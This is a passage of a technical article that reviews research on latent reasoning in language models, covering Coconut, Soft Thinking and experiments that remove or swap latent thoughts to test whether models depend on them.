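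Attention also links one step to the next, by giving later positions access to the keys and values of every earlier position. In Llama 3.1 8B, these come to about a million bits per token across all 32 layers. But attention can't move a result back to an earlier layer. If the model works out at layer 30 that an invoice is overdue, later positions can read this at layers 31 and 32 but not at layer 5. Only a token can carry the result back to the first layer, and the argument in *AI 2027* is about this backward route.

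A long chain of reasoning tokens can carry more than 17 bits back into the model. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and its chains averaged 4,326 tokens. At up to 17.2 bits each, those tokens could carry about 74,000 bits, nearly as many as the 81,920 that one of the model's vectors can hold.

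A latent thought also can't contain anything new about the problem, because the text so far determines the thought. Any benefit has to come from giving early layers the results of late ones in a form those early layers can use.

Another reply is that choosing tokens corrects errors. Suppose each step enlarges small errors by 10 per cent. After 50 steps, an error in a vector that the model keeps feeding back has grown more than a hundredfold. If the model instead chooses a token at each step, an error too small to change the choice disappears, because a given token always has the same embedding. But the model also discards the vector's information about the runner-up tokens.

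Written steps also give training a target at every position. Xiong, Garg and colleagues (2026) blame the lack of such targets for the instability of latent reasoning. In *SuperThoughts*, they tested a compromise in which the model packs two known tokens of a written chain into one input vector and predicts the next two, using a small extra module for the second. This halved the number of steps, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 72.4 to 55.6 per cent. When the model went back to single tokens wherever the extra module's confidence was below 99.9 per cent, accuracy recovered to 73.0 per cent, and chains were still 36 per cent shorter. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from predicting two tokens at once, not from reading two tokens out of one vector. This fits with the finding that frozen models can read hundreds of tokens from crammed vectors.

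### Coconut and Soft Thinking

The best-known method for training latent thoughts is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The last hidden vector has the same width as an embedding, so the model can take it directly as input. Training starts from written chains of thought. Each stage replaces one more written step with a latent thought, beginning with the first step, until no written steps remain. The loss covers only the remaining written steps and the answer, so the latent thoughts have no training targets of their own.

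Soft Thinking, a 2025 method, needs no training. The model calculates its next-token probabilities as usual, but instead of choosing one token it averages their embeddings:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k \, e_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $e_k$ is its embedding. If the model gives "March" a probability of one half and "April" and "May" one quarter each, the next input is half the embedding of "March" plus a quarter of each of the other two embeddings.

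Both methods might let a model keep several possible next steps, or *parallel candidates*, in one vector. The papers call this superposition, a term also used for the different idea of storing more features than a vector has dimensions.

The main theoretical case for parallel candidates is *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which studies paths through a network of nodes joined by one-way links. Suppose that every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. To find out whether Rex is a blicket, a written chain has to try either "wug" or "zug" first, and it may have to go back. A latent thought can include both. In the paper's construction, the thought after $c$ steps is

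$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of all nodes within $c$ links of the start and $u_v$ is the direction for node $v$. The first layer of the transformer collects the two ends of each link at one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose starting node is in the sum, and attention adds the nodes at the other ends. One step therefore extends every path at once. Two layers are enough, and the number of steps is at most the length of the longest shortest path. The best known method for written steps in a transformer of fixed depth takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

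Recording which of 28 nodes the search has reached requires little capacity, at most 28 bits. The theory shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

### Mixtures of almost one token

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether existing models use parallel candidates when given them. In Soft Thinking with QwQ-32B, the weights of the mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, or 0.26 bits. A mixture of 96 per cent one token and 4 per cent another has about the same entropy. When the alternatives had some weight, they were often punctuation marks, such as "(" against "{", or prepositions, rather than different ways to solve the problem.

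Every 50 steps, they also ran the model twice from the same point, once with the mixture and once with only its most probable token. The resulting hidden vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. They also compared predictions inside the model using the *logit lens*, which multiplies the hidden vector at an intermediate layer by the unembedding table, as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, the two runs gave almost identical predictions.

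Similar results are expected from inputs this similar. A stronger test mixed the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens in equal parts, and the predictions in the middle layers still nearly matched those for a single token. But mixing three tokens equally lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 97.1 to 94.0 per cent and made the chains a quarter longer. Ordinary Soft Thinking shortened the chains slightly but didn't improve accuracy, which was about 96.8 per cent.

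Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trace the collapse to pretraining. When they gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens, its last layers always produced a confident prediction. A copy with random weights stayed close to maximum uncertainty, and the confidence developed gradually over training. Next-token training probably teaches models to commit to one token. But a confident final prediction doesn't rule out that earlier layers held several candidates in parallel, since a model that had compared several options would also end up with one.

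The 0.26-bit figure also matters for the bandwidth argument, because if the model is that sure of its next token, a token sampled from those weights adds only about a quarter of a bit to what the earlier text already determines. In that sense, the 17-bit limit is rarely a constraint. But the first layers can't make the same prediction by themselves, so the token may still give them much more usable information than that.

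### Removing latent thoughts

Soft Thinking uses models that were never trained on mixtures, so a model trained to produce latent thoughts is a fairer test. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to fine-tune four small pretrained models on ProsQA, a puzzle set that Hao and colleagues designed to reward searching several paths. The puzzles are like the one about Rex, and each offers two answers. After training, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the latent thoughts and checked which answer the model assigned a higher probability.

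| Model | Written steps | Latent thoughts | Latent thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Coconut training clearly helped these models, but they had learned to solve the puzzles without the latent thoughts. When GPT-2 was trained on written steps, the logit lens showed the next node on the path as most probable at first, and the final answer as most probable only at the last step. When GPT-2 was trained with Coconut, the final answer was most probable from the first latent thought onwards. The Coconut model apparently finds the answer while it reads the question, then keeps it through the latent thoughts.

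On 17 of 500 test puzzles, however, the Coconut model was right only with its latent thoughts, and on those puzzles it was much less sure of the answer beforehand.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can bypass latent thoughts in the same way. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves et al., 2026) tested four of them: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. Each produces a block of vectors, typically 6 to 12, meant to work like a mental image. Training pushes these vectors towards *oracle vectors*, which an image encoder or a teacher model computes from a helpful intermediate picture, usually a crop of the original.

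Viveiros and colleagues replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or the oracle vectors for part of an unrelated picture, or left them out. For every model on both main benchmarks, at least one of these replacements kept accuracy within two points of normal. LVR improved on one benchmark, from 68 per cent with its own vectors to 76 per cent with zeros. A single replacement that preserves accuracy is enough to show that the model can reach that accuracy without the content of its vectors. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the replacement itself can disrupt the model. This probably happened to one version of Monet, which fell from 76 to 41 per cent with zeros but scored 78 per cent with no vectors.

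*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing every one of Monet's latent thoughts with the same fixed vector changed scores by at most one point on three benchmarks. It also reports that, in three such models, the vectors at any given position were very similar across different pictures and questions, and grew more alike as the latent reasoning went on.

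Swapping latent thoughts between problems gives a comparable result for text. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this with exam questions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy changed by at most 3.4 points, while swapping written steps lowered it by 19 to 50 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on logic puzzles, not exam questions, so the models may never have learned to store anything useful for the exam in their latent thoughts. Written steps for another question can also actively mislead a model. Swapping latent thoughts did change between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers, but most of those changes didn't affect the score.

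### When the input is not enough

If the question or picture already contains everything the model needs in an easily readable form, training does not push the model to rely on its latent thoughts. A crop of a picture, for example, adds nothing useful if the model also has the whole picture. Viveiros and colleagues tested this explanation on LanteRn, first by training a version with placeholder tokens instead of oracle vectors. It reached 79 per cent, the same as the version with oracle vectors.

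They then masked the relevant part of each picture during training, so that the model could get that information only from the oracle vectors. The resulting model depended on its vectors, unlike the earlier model with the same architecture, which had ignored them. It scored 75 per cent with oracle vectors and between 59 and 61 per cent with the dummy replacements.

Masking a picture is artificial because it removes the answer from the input. In a second test, the input was complete but hard to use. The model received two Tetris-like shapes, one a rotated copy of the other. It had to apply the same rotation to a third shape and pick the result from four candidates. The oracle vectors came from a picture that showed the rotation.

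| Source of the vectors | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 86 |
| The model's own | 33 |
| Another puzzle's picture | 30 |
| Noise | 26 |
| Zeros | 25 |
| Separate model trained with placeholders | 34 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy. The oracle vectors add a lot of usable information, although they add none in Shannon's sense, because the two shapes in the input already determine the rotation. Picking one of four candidates takes 2 bits, and by Fano's inequality an accuracy of 86 per cent requires at least 1.2 bits.

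So the model can read useful vectors but can't produce them. Its own vectors for different puzzles had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and matching them to the right oracle vectors worked no better than chance. Viveiros and colleagues found that part of this collapse comes from errors that accumulate from one vector to the next. This supports the argument that discrete tokens help by correcting errors.

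### Training from scratch, width and depth

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found latent thoughts that a model seems to both produce and depend on. They trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. The model has to name the first node on the path after one latent thought, the second after two, and so on. In one training run of a two-layer model, removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 96.0 per cent with latent thoughts and 30.9 per cent without them.

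The logit lens also showed parallel candidates in these models. At intermediate steps, the correct next node had the highest probability, but wrong neighbours also had substantial probability. The same happened when the model had first been trained on written steps, so training on discrete tokens doesn't always prevent parallel candidates.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then compared models with about 15 million parameters each, making the deeper ones narrower. The table shows these results next to those for models with a width of 768 at every depth. It gives accuracy with and without latent thoughts, averaged over three runs.

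| Layers | Width 768, with | Width 768, without | Width at equal size | Equal size, with | Equal size, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 30.9 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 33.2 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 83.4 | 67.9 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 71.7 | 54.4 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

The paper concludes that width matters far more than depth, because among models of equal size, the wide, shallow ones did much better and relied more on their latent thoughts. But most of the decline from wide, shallow models to narrow, deep ones may come from depth, perhaps because deeper models are harder to train this way or find shortcuts more easily. With width fixed at 768, deeper models showed nearly the same decline, and at 12 layers a model of width 320 did as well as one of width 768. The results without latent thoughts also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of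 25 points at four layers and width 768.

Better evidence that width matters comes from two-layer models that differ only in width. Accuracy was 65 per cent at width 64, 75 per cent at 256, 92 per cent at 384 and 97 per cent at 768. Adding layers to a model of width 64 raised accuracy to at most 68 per cent.

Narrow models have enough room to store the nodes, so they must fail for another reason, possibly their attention heads. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues put the width of their graphs at about 28 nodes, and a vector of 64 numbers can hold 28 perpendicular directions. But with eight heads, a model of width 64 has only eight numbers per head for matching a thought against the links, so the nodes' directions must overlap. At width 384, each head has 48 numbers, enough to keep the directions of 28 nodes from overlapping.

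### Necessary but interchangeable

Without latent thoughts, the two-layer model's accuracy of 13.8 per cent is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two offered answers, so it must often name a node that isn't one of them. This may be because it was trained to use the number of latent thoughts to determine which node on the path to name. With none, it may name an early node even if it could find the last one. Part of the drop could then come from losing this count rather than the content of the vectors. Swapping latent thoughts between puzzles with paths of equal length would change the content but keep the count.

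*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of this kind, in a model called RoT that learns its latent thoughts from pictures of written solutions. Deleting or randomising the latent thoughts reduced accuracy from 43 to 1 per cent. Replacing them with latent thoughts from a different problem left accuracy at 42 per cent, and using the same vectors for every problem left it at 43.

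A constant vector has an entropy of zero, so it carries no information about the problem. RoT still needs it because it was trained with such vectors always between the question and the answer, and its later layers have adapted to them. Similarly, the words "The answer is" in a written prompt can be the same for every question, yet deleting them may change what the model does next.

Deleting the vectors shows only whether the model needs something in that place, while swapping in vectors from another problem shows whether it needs the ones for this particular problem.

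| System | Own vectors | Removed | From another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 43 | 1 | 42 |
| DLR-SFT | 53 | 51 | 53 |
| LanteRn on held-out pictures | 83 | 82 | 82 |
| Coconut, GPT-2 on ProsQA | 99 | 99 | – |
| Coconut, Llama 3 8B on exam questions | 61 | – | 61 |
| From scratch, two layers | 96 | 31 | – |

DLR-SFT, which Wei and colleagues also tested, has the opposite weakness to RoT. It chooses its latent thoughts from a fixed list of codes, and a decoder can recover intermediate reasoning from them, but the model doesn't use that information to answer. When Wei and colleagues hid the question at the answering stage and kept the latent thoughts, accuracy fell to 1 per cent.

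To make a model use the content, Wei and colleagues trained the latent thoughts with a separate reader that must answer from them without receiving the question. A second frozen decoder must recover the written solution from the same vectors. As with the masked pictures, blocking the easy route during training led the model to use the vectors. On a set of maths word problems, it scored 63.8 per cent, compared with 37.8 for RoT with the same number of latent thoughts.

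### Evidence for richer latent thoughts

Other researchers argue that latent thoughts already hold real reasoning. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut-style models, mainly on maths word problems. They found that a linear map can turn latent thoughts into good approximations of the hidden vectors for the matching written steps, and they describe the early latent thoughts as causally critical.

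Their interventions support a weaker claim. Removing all the latent thoughts changed 10.7 per cent of the answers. This is more than the accuracy lost on ProsQA, although changing an answer doesn't always lower accuracy. Inserting latent thoughts from another problem changed only 2.5 per cent of the answers, whereas inserting another problem's written steps changed 95 per cent. Inserting another problem's latent thoughts therefore did less harm than removing them all, a pattern that was much stronger in RoT.

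Chang and colleagues also adjusted an early latent thought in the direction that made the correct answer more probable. This changed 24.1 per cent of the answers, which shows that the model responds to that vector, but not what the vector normally contains, because the adjustment used the correct answer, much as optimising a vector to store a text uses that text.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Viveiros and colleagues cite work by Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), who could shorten or remove latent thoughts on logic problems without hurting performance but found that they mattered more in maths. A small model may be able to find a path through a short puzzle in one pass, while arithmetic with several steps depends more on intermediate results.

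The best-performing method constrains latent thoughts more tightly. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) restricts each one to a weighted average of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking, but trains the model to produce averages that summarise two or four tokens of a written solution. A Llama model with one billion parameters scored 52.4 per cent on maths word problems using this method with about 13 latent thoughts, compared with 49.4 per cent using written solutions with 70 tokens and 23.1 per cent using Coconut with six latent thoughts.

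When Deng and colleagues used unrestricted hidden vectors in the same method, accuracy fell to 41.1 per cent. The same change lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's score on harder problems by 12 points. The unrestricted vectors should have done better according to the bandwidth argument. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's early layers, which have learned to read embeddings but handle other vectors poorly.

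They also claim that these latent thoughts hold several candidate solutions in parallel. For each problem, they collected several correct solutions and measured how strongly the token probabilities at each latent thought supported each solution. On average, the support was spread over three or four solutions. But different solutions to one problem share many numbers and operations, so a vector that follows a single solution would also give some support to the others. Testing whether the model uses the alternatives would require an intervention, such as removing from the average the tokens that belong to only one solution and checking whether the model becomes less likely to finish with that solution.
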